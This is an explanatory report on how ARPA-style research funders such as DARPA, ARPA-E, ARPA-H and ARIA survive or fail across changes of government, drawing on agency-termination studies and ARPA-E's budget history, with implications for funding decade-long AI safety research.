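# How ARPA-style research agencies survive changes of government, and what that means for funding AI safety

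## What an ARPA-style agency is and how a government can end or weaken one

An ARPA-style agency is a public funder of research that is too risky for companies and most other science funders. Its expert staff serve fixed terms and have wide freedom to choose, steer and stop projects. The name comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, which the US Department of Defense set up in 1958. The US government later copied the model for energy (ARPA-E) and health (ARPA-H), and the United Kingdom created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). These agencies pay universities, companies and other bodies to do the research, and expect most of it to fall short of its aims.

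Research of this kind may take ten years to pay off, and governments usually change sooner. A new government therefore inherits an agency with many failures and few finished successes, and can easily find reasons to cut it. That matters to any field that hopes to get funding from such an agency for a decade, including AI safety, the research that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

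### The life of one programme

The ARPA model depends on the programme director, whom DARPA and ARPA-H call a program manager. At the National Science Foundation, a conventional US funder, staff generally inherit existing programmes and choose projects mainly from the rankings of a panel of scientists. DARPA's managers create their own programmes and may choose projects without a panel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). The agency's leaders must agree before a project starts or stops, but they rely mainly on the manager's judgement.

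ARIA hires its programme directors for a term and first asks each one to map a neglected area of research, publish a thesis about it and collect criticism. Suraj Bramhavar, an electrical engineer who had worked on a start-up, is the director of one of its early programmes. His thesis was that AI hardware could run at a thousandth of its present cost and energy use. Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, explained the figure in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). He said a thousandfold gain would make the industry rethink its investments, and was so far beyond what companies were attempting that they were unlikely to reach it unaided.

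ARIA reviews the thesis against four tests before it releases any money. The result must be valuable, the work must differ from what others fund, the goal must be clear enough for applicants to work towards, and the design must be responsible. Bramhavar then funded several teams, which partly co-operate and partly compete. Gur said that if one of them turned out to be heading for only a hundredfold gain, the director would probably stop it or move it to a new approach. DARPA's managers do much the same using milestones set before the programme begins, and ARPA-H's managers use "go/no-go" decisions during the programme.

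Even a successful programme ends before it yields a product. ARIA pays for the early stage and hopes that investors or other public bodies will then provide "follow-on funding". Programme directors also serve short terms. DARPA's managers stay three to five years, and the agency estimates that a quarter of them leave each year. The U.S. Code (2019) limits terms at ARPA-E to three years, with renewal allowed. Short terms bring in fresh ideas and remove the temptation to protect a career inside the agency, but some institutional memory is lost. ARPA-E's programmes also last only about three years each, according to the Department of Energy (2025). A ten-year line of research will therefore normally outlast both the programme that began it and the tenure of the person who designed that programme.

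### The four agencies

DARPA began with a Defense Department directive of 7 February 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Five days later, Congress gave the department legal authority to carry out advanced projects. DARPA is still part of that department, which now calls itself the Department of War. It is by far the largest of the four agencies and reports a budget of $4.3 billion for fiscal year 2026. In 2021, about 100 of its roughly 200 government employees were program managers. Its work is intended for the US military, but the internet and satellite navigation also grew partly out of it.

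ARPA-E is part of the Department of Energy. Congress created it in the America COMPETES Act of August 2007, partly on the advice of the National Academies, private bodies that advise the US government on science. The U.S. Code's *Advanced Research Projects Agency—Energy* gives it the task of overcoming "long-term and high-risk technological barriers" in energy. The agency has received between about $200 million and $450 million a year, according to *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026), and has supported more than 1,700 projects since 2009. Private companies and investors must want the technology, because the government is not the main customer.

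Congress gave ARPA-H, an agency in the Department of Health and Human Services, its first $1 billion in a spending law of March 2022, and set out its powers that December in its founding statute, the PREVENT Pandemics Act. Sekar and Gallo (2023), in *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)*, describe an unusual compromise that placed the agency inside the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, but had its director report to the health secretary. ARPA-H has about 130 staff and a budget of $1.5 billion. It aims its results at the commercial market, or at investors who can develop them further.

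ARIA is the newest of these agencies and has no single field. The UK Parliament created it through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, which became law on 24 February 2022, and it began work in January 2023. Its parent department is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022), a set of notes on the law, gives its initial planned funding as £800 million. By late 2024, ARIA was running seven programmes. It too lacks a government customer, and relies on start-ups and established companies to bring its inventions into use.

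### How the money arrives

In the United States, the funding process starts with the president's yearly budget request, which has no legal force. The House of Representatives and the Senate each work out their own figures and then agree on an appropriation, the law by which Congress gives an agency money for a fiscal year (FY). FY2027, for example, began on 1 October 2026. The final amount can be very different from the request. For ARPA-H's first year, President Biden asked for $6.5 billion, the House proposed $3 billion, the Senate proposed $2.4 billion, and the final law provided $1 billion, according to ARPA-H's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees*.

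Congress can create an agency without funding it. It authorised ARPA-E in 2007 but gave it no money for two years. When lawmakers fail to agree on a budget by 1 October, they usually pass a continuing resolution, which temporarily funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level. These resolutions normally forbid new activities, which can hinder an agency whose main work is starting new projects.

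After Congress appropriates money, the agency must still obligate it, which means committing it legally, for example by signing an award. Congress often sets a deadline. ARPA-H had until 30 September 2024 to obligate its first $1 billion.

The British system has fewer steps. In a spending review, the Treasury sets each department's budget for several years at once. ARIA's sponsor department, the ministry that answers for it in Parliament, then gives ARIA its share. This lets an agency plan further ahead than yearly appropriations would, but gives legislators less chance to rescue one that ministers no longer favour. Under the law, ministers "may make grants to ARIA", with conditions if they wish, but they are not obliged to.

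### Six threats

A government that dislikes an ARPA-style agency, or simply wants the money for something else, can threaten it in six ways.

The most straightforward way to end an agency is to abolish it. Congress can repeal an agency's founding law or stop funding it. In March 2017, President Trump asked Congress to remove all of ARPA-E's funding, arguing that "the private sector is better positioned to finance disruptive energy research". Time pointed out that month that Congress could still fund the agency. In Britain, a minister can dissolve ARIA by regulations, but only with the approval of both Houses of Parliament and once ten years have passed since its founding Act became law. Parliament could dissolve it sooner by passing a new Act.

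An agency survives a budget cut but runs fewer programmes. Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA at the time of the Lords hearing, called the programme director "the unit of scale", so less money means fewer directors and fewer attempts at a breakthrough. Because the agency has already committed money to its current programmes, a cut tends to fall on those that have not yet begun, and it can do years of damage before any researcher loses a grant.

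Withheld money is harder to notice than a budget cut because the published budget stays the same. Impoundment is when the executive delays or refuses to spend money that Congress has appropriated. In a rescission, Congress passes a law cancelling money that the agency has not yet obligated. If an appropriation has a deadline, a long enough delay has the same effect as cancelling it. British ministers can restrict an agency's funding more simply, by holding back a grant or attaching conditions to it.

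A government can remove an agency's leaders through its control over appointments. The US president appoints ARPA-H's director. British ministers can remove ARIA's executives only for reasons of national security, but they can dismiss the chair on any ground they consider appropriate, and the chair appoints the executives. A government can also reduce the staff below them without dismissing anyone. If a quarter of DARPA's program managers leave each year, a two-year hiring freeze would empty close to half the posts.

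Redirection means changing what the agency funds to suit a new government's priorities. Between 1993 and 1995 the Clinton administration dropped "Defense" from DARPA's name and pushed it towards technologies with civilian as well as military uses. Congress ordered the old name restored in 1996. ARPA-H's request for FY2027 ties its work to the Trump administration's "Make America Healthy Again" agenda. Legislators can also redirect an agency, and more precisely. In 2003 Congress restricted spending on Total Information Awareness, a DARPA programme for finding terrorists by searching a large database, after critics attacked it as an invasion of Americans' privacy, while the rest of DARPA carried on. Some redirection is legitimate, since voters may reasonably expect a public funder to follow public priorities, but it still harms researchers in the middle of ten-year projects.

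The sixth threat is merger, or the loss of the parent department. An agency folded into a larger funder may keep its staff but lose its distinctive freedoms. Congress had this in mind when it designed ARPA-H. The House wanted an agency separate from NIH, while the Senate preferred to keep it inside NIH with some independence. The final law put it in NIH, exempted its awards from NIH's peer review, barred it from NIH's existing campus and generally barred it from hiring people who had worked at NIH in the previous three years. Those rules protect the agency from its parent, but they would help less if a government broke up the parent, because the agency would then need a new department, a new budget line and a new minister willing to argue for it.

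These threats can combine without looking like an attack on the agency. For example, an invented agency receives $400 million every year for a decade. In its first year, a programme director starts work on mathematical proofs that an AI system will stay within set limits, which the researchers expect to take ten years. She signs three-year awards worth $60 million. In the third year, an election brings in a government that cares more about cheap electricity. It leaves the budget alone and appoints a new head of the agency. The programme director's term ends, and her successor wants to fund work on power grids instead. The awards end on schedule with half the milestones met, and by the fifth year the research teams have broken up.

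Nobody in this case broke a rule, and the model is meant to use short terms and short programmes. In a count of surviving agencies, this one would be a success. Ten years of research in three-year programmes needs three renewals. If each renewal had a 70 per cent chance, independent of the others, the work would be renewed all three times in about one case in three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

### Why the design invites attack

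A government pays for an ARPA-style agency every year, but the benefits may not appear for a decade. The National Academies reviewed ARPA-E in 2017, eight years after its first funding, when the agency was facing abolition. They found that "sufficient time has not passed for outcomes to have become evident", as E&E News' *National Academies tout research program Trump wants to kill* reported. ARPA-E's defenders could show that it hired capable people and ran its programmes well, but not yet that it had transformed the energy system. The reviewers also warned that pressure for short-term successes "would pose a significant risk of harming its efforts", according to Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks*.

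Failures come early and are easy to describe. DARPA once paid for research into telepathy for spying, and for a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through the jungles of Vietnam. One of its directors called the elephant a "damn fool" project and ended it before Congress could look into it. Clifford told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that he would be comfortable if all but one of ARIA's early programmes missed their goals. He wanted this understood in advance so that nobody would take one failed programme as proof that the agency was failing. That is a sensible position for a funder with a ten-year view, but a minister looking for savings could quote it against the agency.

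By the time a project succeeds, a later government is likely to be in office, and the agency will not earn income from the success. ARIA leaves intellectual property with the institutions it funds, and Clifford said that innovators capture only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations. The rest spreads through the economy, where few people will connect it with a grant made years before. DARPA has some protection from this problem because its parent department also buys weapons and equipment and can use the results. Baroness Neville-Jones, a member of the committee, observed that ARIA has no such relationship. Gur agreed and pointed to ARPA-E, where he had been one of the first programme directors, as an earlier agency that had to find its customers in the private sector.

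## How often governments abolish agencies, and which copies of DARPA failed

Political scientists long believed that governments hardly ever abolish agencies. If they were right, a change of government would be much less of a threat to an ARPA-style agency. The best-known evidence came from Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which checked how many of the organisations inside US executive departments in 1923 still existed in 1973. Of about 175, 27 (15 per cent) had gone.

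Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached a very different result. He used the US government's official manual of its agencies to list 426 that began between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ceased to exist. He puts the share at 62 per cent, but his counts give 59 per cent, which is also the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

### Why the two counts differ

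Kaufman compared two lists fifty years apart, so he missed the many agencies that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traced the 63 federal organisations that began in Franklin Roosevelt's first term. More than half lasted no longer than 12 years, and none of those appears among Kaufman's 27. Sixteen of the 63 still existed in 2007.

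The organisations on Kaufman's first list were also unusually likely to survive. Many carried out core tasks of the state, and all belonged to executive departments. Boin and colleagues point out that Kaufman admitted his selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity". Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so his sample is the better comparison for ARPA-E, ARPA-H and ARIA.

He defined termination fairly broadly. An agency counted if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed while its staff and some of its work carried on. In 1995, for example, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and road haulage, and gave its remaining work to a new board in the Department of Transportation. An ARPA-style agency could lose its distinctive freedoms in a change like that, even if the public hardly noticed.

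Neither count fits ARPA-style agencies exactly. Lewis left out research and educational institutions, such as the National Institute of Mental Health, so his figures are only a rough guide to the risks facing a research funder.

### From a yearly risk to a ten-year chance

The 59 per cent figure is hard to apply to any one agency, because some agencies in the sample had fifty years in which they could have ended and others had only a few. The annual risk of abolition, which is the chance that an agency existing at the start of a year ends during it, is more useful. The 426 agencies supplied 6,550 "agency-years" of data, one for each calendar year that each agency existed. Over that time 251 agencies ended, an average annual risk of about 3.8 per cent.

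If the annual risk is a constant *h*, the chance of surviving *t* years is:

(1 − *h*)^*t*

An agency's chance of lasting ten years is the product of its chances of surviving each year. If the risk of abolition is 2 per cent a year, the chance of lasting ten years is 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent. If the risk is 5 per cent a year, it is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent.

| Annual risk of abolition | Chance of lasting 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
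|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (Kaufman's losses, spread evenly over 50 years) | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 3.8% (average for Lewis's agencies) | 82% | 68% | 46% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Raising the annual chance of abolition from 2 to 5 per cent raises the chance over ten years from 18 to 40 per cent.

In practice the risk changes from year to year, so the chance of survival is (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) and so on, where each *h* is the risk for one year. Applying this to a real agency requires knowing what raises or lowers that risk.

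### Changes of party and minister

Lewis found that a US agency's risk of abolition rose by about 67 per cent when the president came from a different party than the president under whom it was created. The risk was also about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, because an agency's defenders then had no branch of government from which to block abolition. A new majority in the House of Representatives made little difference by itself.

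Agencies were at greatest risk when one party had created them while in full control and the other party then took full control. He estimates that this raised the risk of abolition by 236 per cent. For an agency with a normal risk of 2 per cent a year, the risk would rise to 6.7 per cent. If the other party keeps full control for two years out of ten, the agency's chance of surviving the decade falls from 82 to about 74 per cent, so most agencies in this position would still survive.

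Governments also abolish agencies that their own party created. Democrats created all of the New Deal organisations, and Boin and colleagues found that Democratic presidents with Democratic Congresses abolished 83 per cent of those that did not survive. The ones that existed to provide relief during an economic crisis lasted only about eight years on average.

*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracked individual programmes rather than whole agencies. It covered domestic programmes that the federal government started between 1971 and 2003, and found that they were less secure when the party balance in Congress had shifted since their creation. This is closer to the risk a researcher faces, since a programme can end while its agency survives.

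Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied 723 British public bodies that operated at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. They found that right-wing governments abolished more agencies than left-wing ones, but that a change of governing party did not make abolition more likely. They had expected it to, because a British government with a majority faces few obstacles in Parliament.

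*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues) studied a different group, the executive agencies that deliver services for UK ministries, from 1989 to 2012. It found that ministers tended to abolish agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially agencies that attracted a lot of media attention.

Both results can be true, because the two teams studied different kinds of body and ministers change far more often than governing parties do. A new minister may want to be seen to change things even when the previous one belonged to the same party. For ARIA, this suggests a reshuffle could be as dangerous as an election. But ARIA is more independent of ministers than an executive agency is, and Greasley and Hanretty found that the more substantial kinds of arm's-length body, with their own staff and budgets, lasted longer than the rest.

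They also found that regulators lasted longer than other bodies. A government that abolishes an independent regulator may frighten investors, who relied on it to keep the rules stable. A research funder has less of this protection. Scientists may also make long-term plans that depend on it, but disappointing them does the government less harm, and the harm comes later.

### Legal basis

An agency is safer if Congress created it by law. Lewis found that such agencies were about half as likely to end in a given year as those that presidents or departments created by order. Congress normally has to act again to abolish a statutory agency, and by then the agency may have won supporters on the committees that oversee and fund it. Kaufman had found no difference between the two kinds.

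The New Deal organisations fit the newer finding. Boin and colleagues found that those Congress created by law lasted 37 years on average, compared with 23 for the others. The eight created by executive or departmental order lasted only eight and a half years.

A rough adjustment shows how much this could matter. About half of the agency-years in the US data belong to statutory agencies. If their risk is half that of the others and the overall average is 3.8 per cent, a statutory agency faces a risk of about 2.5 per cent a year and has a 77 per cent chance of lasting ten years. This ignores every other difference between the two groups, but it suggests that the 2 per cent case in the table fits ARPA-E or ARPA-H better than the 5 per cent case, at least for outright abolition.

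### Age

An older theory held that an agency is most at risk just after its creation, before it has gathered allies, and then becomes steadily safer. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) tested this in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, using a revised version of the same data. They removed the agencies that were always meant to be temporary. Of the 398 that remained, 227 had ended.

One study started from a mathematical model of a politician who does not know how good a new agency is. Bad news about the agency, such as a scandal or a costly mistake, arrives rarely and at random. Each piece of bad news makes the politician think the agency is more prone to failure, while a quiet period has the opposite effect. Closing the agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so the politician waits until the evidence is strong enough to justify closing it.

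This predicts that the risk of abolition starts low, because nobody has learned much yet. It rises as the worst agencies run into trouble, then falls because the agencies that remain have mostly good records. The data broadly fitted this pattern. The risk peaked at about five years in the raw figures and between five and twelve years in the statistical models. Carpenter and Lewis favour twelve in their conclusion. The pattern held even after they allowed for changes of party.

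The timing is bad for an ARPA-style agency, which at that age has more failures than successes to show. How bad depends on whether politicians treat a failed experiment as a failure of the agency. The model can't be used to determine this, because Carpenter and Lewis had no data on scandals or mistakes and so could not check whether abolitions followed them.

### Money and performance

The United States government seems less likely to close agencies when money is short. Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency under constant budget deficits had a better chance of lasting fifty years than one under surpluses, by more than 15 percentage points. They argue that closing an agency costs money at first, because the government has to pay departing staff and win over the agency's supporters, and another body usually takes over some of the work. The result should be treated with some caution, because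 it was weaker when they allowed for the number of new agencies that began each year.

In Britain, by contrast, Greasley and Hanretty found that high government debt raised the risk of termination, particularly under left-wing governments. Debt and the yearly deficit are different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. A British government may also find it easier to close an agency, since it does not usually have to bargain with a separate legislature. The safest conclusion is that tight budgets do not reliably protect agencies or lead to their termination. They may make a government more inclined to cut an agency's budget than to abolish it, and none of these studies counts a budget cut as a termination.

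Good performance does not seem to protect agencies much either. James and colleagues found that British executive agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to disappear than those that met them. The replacements also performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on government funding were somewhat safer, but that is little help to ARPA-E, ARPA-H and ARIA, which are funded almost entirely with public money.

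### Copies of DARPA that barely started

All of these studies cover only agencies that existed. Many discussions of the ARPA model have a similar bias, because they start with DARPA and other successes. A fair count should also include the copies that governments promised or wrote into law but never properly built.

**HSARPA.** The Homeland Security Act of 2002 created the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency within the new Department of Homeland Security. The act also set up a fund for the agency to award and authorised $500 million for FY2003. But an authorisation only permits spending, and HSARPA never controlled a dependable budget of that size. Its money came through the department's Science and Technology Directorate, whose leaders decided how independent it was.

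Those leaders faced pressure to deliver equipment quickly to border officers, airports and emergency services, which left less room for the long-term, risky research that DARPA does. In 2006 a new head of the directorate reorganised it and left HSARPA with only a small part of the research budget. Later leaders expanded HSARPA again into a large division that managed much of the directorate's ordinary research, then abolished it as a separate division in 2018, although Congress had not repealed the law. For much of the roughly fifteen years that HSARPA kept its name, it had little in common with DARPA.

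The 2018 farm bill created the Agriculture Advanced Research and Development Authority (**AgARDA**) as a pilot project in the Department of Agriculture to support risky, long-term research on problems such as crop and animal diseases. Congress authorised $50 million a year for FY2019 to FY2023, but provided no money for the first three years and only $1 million for FY2022. That could pay for some planning, but not for programme directors with projects to fund.

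**ARPA-I.** The infrastructure law of November 2021 created the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Infrastructure in the Department of Transportation to develop new technology for roads, bridges, railways and other transport systems. The law set no budget for the agency, authorising only "such sums as are necessary", and its first appropriation, for FY2023, was $3.2 million. At first, the department planned the agency and asked researchers for ideas. The same law provided hundreds of billions of dollars for building and repairing infrastructure, so ARPA-I was short of money because Congress gave priority to other spending.

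Canada's Liberal Party promised a Canadian version of DARPA in its 2021 election platform, with C$2 billion to start it. The party won the election, but its April 2022 budget instead proposed an innovation and investment agency with C$1 billion over five years. The government now cited Finland and Israel as its models, and wanted the agency to help existing companies do more research.

By 2023 the plan had become the Canada Innovation Corporation. Parliament passed a law to create it that June, but in December the government postponed its full launch to as late as 2026–27. Officials and ministers had turned the original idea into a different one before anyone had hired a programme director. This happened without a change of governing party, as the Liberals were in office throughout. In 2025 the party promised another research body modelled on DARPA, called BOREALIS, this time for defence.

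These four cases have little to do with abolition as Lewis measured it. AgARDA and ARPA-I would count as survivors as long as they remained in law and on the government's list of agencies. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that a government can leave an agency "effectively dead" by cutting its budget. They left such cases out, partly because they thought them rare, but these cases are common among copies of DARPA.

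Since 2002 the US government has set up six copies of DARPA. Three of them, ARPA-E, ARPA-H and IARPA (which serves the intelligence agencies), grew into substantial research funders that kept the ARPA model. The other three, HSARPA, AgARDA and ARPA-I, did not. Six cases are far too few for a reliable rate, but they show that the survival formula can mislead for new agencies, because it leaves out the chance that an agency never gets going. If a newly announced agency has a 50 per cent chance of getting going and then faces a 2 per cent annual risk of abolition, its chance of starting and lasting ten years is 0.5 × 0.82, or about 41 per cent. For an agency that is already running, the chance of lasting another ten years is about 82 per cent.

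An agency can survive a slow start. ARPA-E had no money for two years, until Congress funded it through the emergency spending law passed in 2009 during the financial crisis. Without that law, ARPA-E might now count as a failed copy of DARPA, like AgARDA.

### DARPA's own narrow escapes

DARPA could easily have been short-lived. It was created as ARPA mainly to run the US space programme, and it lost most of that work within two years. NASA opened in October 1958, eight months after ARPA, and took over civilian space projects. The Defense Department then returned most of the military ones to the Army, Navy and Air Force, which had disliked losing them.

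ARPA survived by moving to problems that were not solely the armed services' responsibility, including defence against ballistic missiles and ways to detect nuclear tests, which the government needed before it could agree to a test ban. It added computing in the early 1960s. The internet work that later made ARPA famous therefore came out of a forced change of direction, and researchers who had joined the agency to work on rockets had to go elsewhere.

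The next threat came from Congress. During the Vietnam War, Senator Mike Mansfield argued that the military was paying for too much university science unrelated to defence. His amendment to a 1969 defence law barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Congress softened the wording a year later, but ARPA still became more careful to justify its work in military terms, and it handed a group of university materials research laboratories to the National Science Foundation.

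This episode did no lasting harm to ARPA as an organisation. In 1972 the department gave it more independence and added "Defense" to its name. Among the scientists, those in the materials laboratories found a new funder, but others had to find a military purpose for their work or another source of money.

Congress went further in 2003 with Total Information Awareness. It first restricted the programme, then cut off most of the funding and closed the DARPA office that ran it. John Poindexter, who headed the office, had already resigned after a second controversy, over a market in which traders could have bet on events such as assassinations. Some of the research continued under the intelligence agencies. Congress left the rest of DARPA alone, which suggests that an agency with many separate programmes can survive the disgrace of one of them.

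DARPA has probably lasted so long partly because its customer is the military. Senior officers have a reason to defend an agency whose results they can use, and they can point to finished equipment when a new government asks what it has achieved. Both parties in Congress vote for a large defence budget every year. DARPA gets less than 1 per cent of it, so abolishing the agency would save little.

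But an agency with government customers can still fail. HSARPA had several, including the Coast Guard and the border agencies, and their demand for quick results helped push it away from long-term research. DARPA also lost its space work to customers that wanted it for themselves. Two things seem to have helped DARPA: its customer was rich enough to fund long-term research as well as immediate needs, and department leaders kept the agency separate from the armed services. IARPA has a similar arrangement with the intelligence agencies and has lasted since 2007.

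The military connection also limits what DARPA can fund. Since 1969 its managers have had to show that a project could matter to defence, however loosely. A field without such a link cannot count on the protection DARPA has. ARPA-E is a better test of whether an agency can last without that protection, because it depends on private buyers and a president has tried to abolish it.

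## How Congress kept ARPA-E alive against repeated proposals to abolish it

President Trump asked Congress to abolish ARPA-E in each of his first four budget requests, for FY2018 to FY2021. Congress refused every time, and over those years the agency's budget grew from $306 million to $427 million. After Trump returned to office in 2025, he proposed making ARPA-E much smaller instead of abolishing it. Congress rejected a cut that deep but still reduced the agency's budget by almost a quarter.

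| Fiscal year | President's request | Final appropriation | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $350m (Obama) | $306m | +5% |
| 2018 | Abolish (Trump) | $353m | +15% |
| 2019 | Abolish (Trump) | $366m | +4% |
| 2020 | Abolish and cancel $287m (Trump) | $425m | +16% |
| 2021 | Abolish and cancel $332m (Trump) | $427m | under +1% |
| 2022 | $500m (Biden) | $450m | +5% |
| 2023 | $700m (Biden) | $470m | +4% |
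| 2024 | $650m (Biden) | $460m | −2% |
| 2025 | $450m (Biden) | $460m | none |
| 2026 | $200m (Trump) | $350m | −24% |
| 2027 | $200m (Trump) | Not settled in early December 2026 | |

Congress often ignores what presidents of either party ask for. Obama requested $350 million for ARPA-E in the FY2017 spending bill and another $150 million from outside it. The agency got $306 million (Ambrose 2017, *Final FY17 Appropriations*). Biden requested $700 million for FY2023, and Congress provided $470 million. So when Congress refused to abolish ARPA-E from 2018 to 2021, it was partly following ordinary practice, not only showing special loyalty to the agency.

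### FY2018: the House agreed to end the agency

Trump first proposed abolishing ARPA-E in March 2017, before Congress had finished the FY2017 budget. Two months later, Congress completed that budget and gave the agency a small increase. Ambrose took this as a sign of support, but it was a fairly weak one, because the House had proposed $306 million and the Senate $325 million in 2016, before Trump won the election, and lawmakers settled on the House figure.

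The most serious threat to ARPA-E came in the FY2018 budget. The House Appropriations Committee left the agency out of its spending bill, because it accepted the administration's case for leaving this research to the private sector or at least wanted the saving. The full House passed the bill in July 2017 as part of a larger spending package. The Senate committee called the proposal to abolish ARPA-E short-sighted and recommended $330 million.

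Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, so the disagreement over ARPA-E was within the president's own party. One chamber had passed a bill that would have ended the agency, so its survival depended on the other.

The final law, in March 2018, gave ARPA-E $353 million, which was more than either chamber had proposed. Thomas (2018), in *Final FY18 Appropriations*, notes that it was the agency's highest yearly budget up to then. The main reason was that Congress had much more money to distribute overall, because in February 2018 the two parties had agreed to raise the yearly limits on federal spending set by a 2011 law. Congress also increased the budgets of the department's other energy research offices, by 11 per cent for renewable energy and efficiency, 19 per cent for nuclear energy and 9 per cent for fossil energy (Thomas, 2018).

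Without that deal, the House and Senate would have had to agree on a figure between nothing and $330 million. At the midpoint, $165 million, ARPA-E's budget would have fallen by 46 per cent. The agency would probably have survived, but with far fewer new programmes.

### FY2019: the House changed its position

Trump proposed abolishing ARPA-E again in February 2018, before Congress had finished the FY2018 budget. This time the House committee recommended $325 million for the agency and the Senate committee $375 million. They agreed on $366 million in September, just before FY2019 began.

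Republicans still controlled the House, and many of the same members had voted for a bill without ARPA-E a year earlier. The February deal had raised the spending limits for FY2019 too, so the House could now fund the agency without taking money from other programs. This suggests a shortage of money had influenced the earlier vote more than any firm belief that ARPA-E was useless. House leaders may also have seen little point in repeating a fight they had just lost to the Senate.

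### FY2020: a request for less than nothing

In March 2019 the administration's FY2020 request listed ARPA-E's budget as minus $287 million. The figure was negative because the administration wanted no new money for the agency and also wanted Congress to cancel $287 million that the agency already had but had not yet obligated (Clark 2019, *FY2020 Budget Request for the Department of Energy*). The request was $653 million less than the $366 million that Congress had provided for FY2019.

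ARPA-style agencies normally have a lot of unobligated money because Congress provides the whole year's budget at once, but a programme director needs months to design a programme, invite applications and negotiate the awards. ARPA-E's money does not expire at the end of the year, so the agency can carry it over. The $287 million equalled 78 per cent of the FY2019 budget, and cancelling it would have stopped programmes that staff were still preparing.

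ARPA-E obligates the full cost of a project in the year it makes the award, although the researchers spend the money over several years. Clark points out that existing projects could therefore have run to completion even if Congress had agreed to abolish the agency, which the administration expected to close in FY2022. The immediate loss would have fallen on teams that needed a second award to continue their work, because they could not have applied for one.

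Funding projects this way protects researchers better than promising to pay for each year of a project from that year's budget, because a later Congress or president cannot easily take back money the agency has already committed. But the agency can start fewer projects with the same budget, because it pays for several years of work out of one year's appropriation.

By this time Democrats controlled the House. Marcy Kaptur, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the department's budget, said the request "hits a new low" (Thomas 2019, *FY20 Budget Request*). She also rejected the cancellation and reminded officials that the department had broken the law in 2017 by failing to pay some ARPA-E grants promptly.

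The subcommittee's senior Republican, Mike Simpson, was not worried by the request. He said the White House had to propose a budget that fitted the spending limits then planned for the following year, and that Congress would restore the money as it had before. "I've often wondered why a president does a budget," he told the hearing. If he was right, the request was more a way to meet those limits than a plan to close ARPA-E. But the administration had reasons for choosing ARPA-E, and this was the third time it had proposed closing the agency.

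Congress raised the spending limits again in August 2019. The House proposed $425 million for ARPA-E and the Senate committee $428 million, and the final law provided $425 million.

### FY2021: abolition and expansion in the same year

The last of the four proposals came in February 2020, when the administration again asked Congress to abolish ARPA-E, and this time to cancel $332 million in unobligated money. That was equal to about 78 per cent of the agency's budget at the time, roughly the same share as in the previous year's proposal.

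Members of Congress were by then discussing how fast ARPA-E should grow. Thomas (2020), in *FY21 Budget Request*, describes bipartisan bills that would have recommended raising its budget to $750 million by FY2024. A separate bill from Republicans on the House Science Committee recommended $1 billion by FY2029.

For FY2021 the House proposed $435 million for ARPA-E and the Senate committee proposed $430 million. The final law provided $427 million. Trump, who had asked for the agency's abolition ten months earlier, signed the law in December 2020. It also included the Energy Act of 2020, which authorised about $2.9 billion over five years for an expanded ARPA-E.

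The expansion never fully happened, because Congress appropriated only about $2.3 billion over those five years. The committees that write authorising laws do not have to find the money, so they tend to authorise more than Congress later appropriates.

### The arguments for abolition

The administration mainly argued that private investors should pay. If a new battery or reactor could make money, companies would have a reason to develop it, and public funding would only replace private funding. Officials could also point out that some ARPA-E projects had gone on to raise large sums from investors, which might suggest that the technology was attractive enough without government help.

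However, investors usually funded projects after ARPA-E had. An early experiment can remove enough uncertainty to make a later investment reasonable, but a company may not want to pay for the experiment, because it could easily fail and competitors would learn from the result. On this view, later private funding shows that the agency is doing its job. The National Academies took roughly this position in August 2026. According to Hiar, they found that ARPA-E's awards reduced technical risk and helped projects move on to larger funders.

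Settling the question would require knowing what would have happened to the same projects without ARPA-E. Some would surely have found private money. The administration could justify a smaller budget without showing that every project was wasteful, but to justify abolition it had to argue that private investors would replace most of the agency's useful work.

The Department of Energy has since contradicted the argument that the private sector makes ARPA-E unnecessary. Its budget documents for FY2026 and FY2027 describe the agency as working in areas where "industry by itself is not likely to invest". This may not mean that anyone in the administration changed their mind, because the wording closely follows ARPA-E's founding law and officials may have carried it over from earlier years. Still, an administration that wants to keep a small ARPA-E cannot easily make that argument.

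The FY2020 request also gave a different reason for closing the agency, which was to let the department "integrate the positive aspects of ARPA-E" into its other energy research. Merging a small funder into larger ones can save on administration, but this request would have moved ARPA-E's work to offices that were losing most of their own money. According to Clark's figures, it would have cut the department's main energy programmes by 54 per cent in total, and the renewable energy and efficiency office by 86 per cent.

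### Why a request to abolish usually fails

A president who wants to end an agency through the budget has to persuade members of Congress who have little reason to agree. In each chamber, a subcommittee on energy and water writes the section of the budget that includes ARPA-E. It can start from the previous year's figures and ignore the president's request. Members often stay on the same subcommittee for years, and they know which projects are in their states. In 2017 the two Republican senators in charge of the Energy Department's budget and its laws publicly opposed deep cuts to its research.

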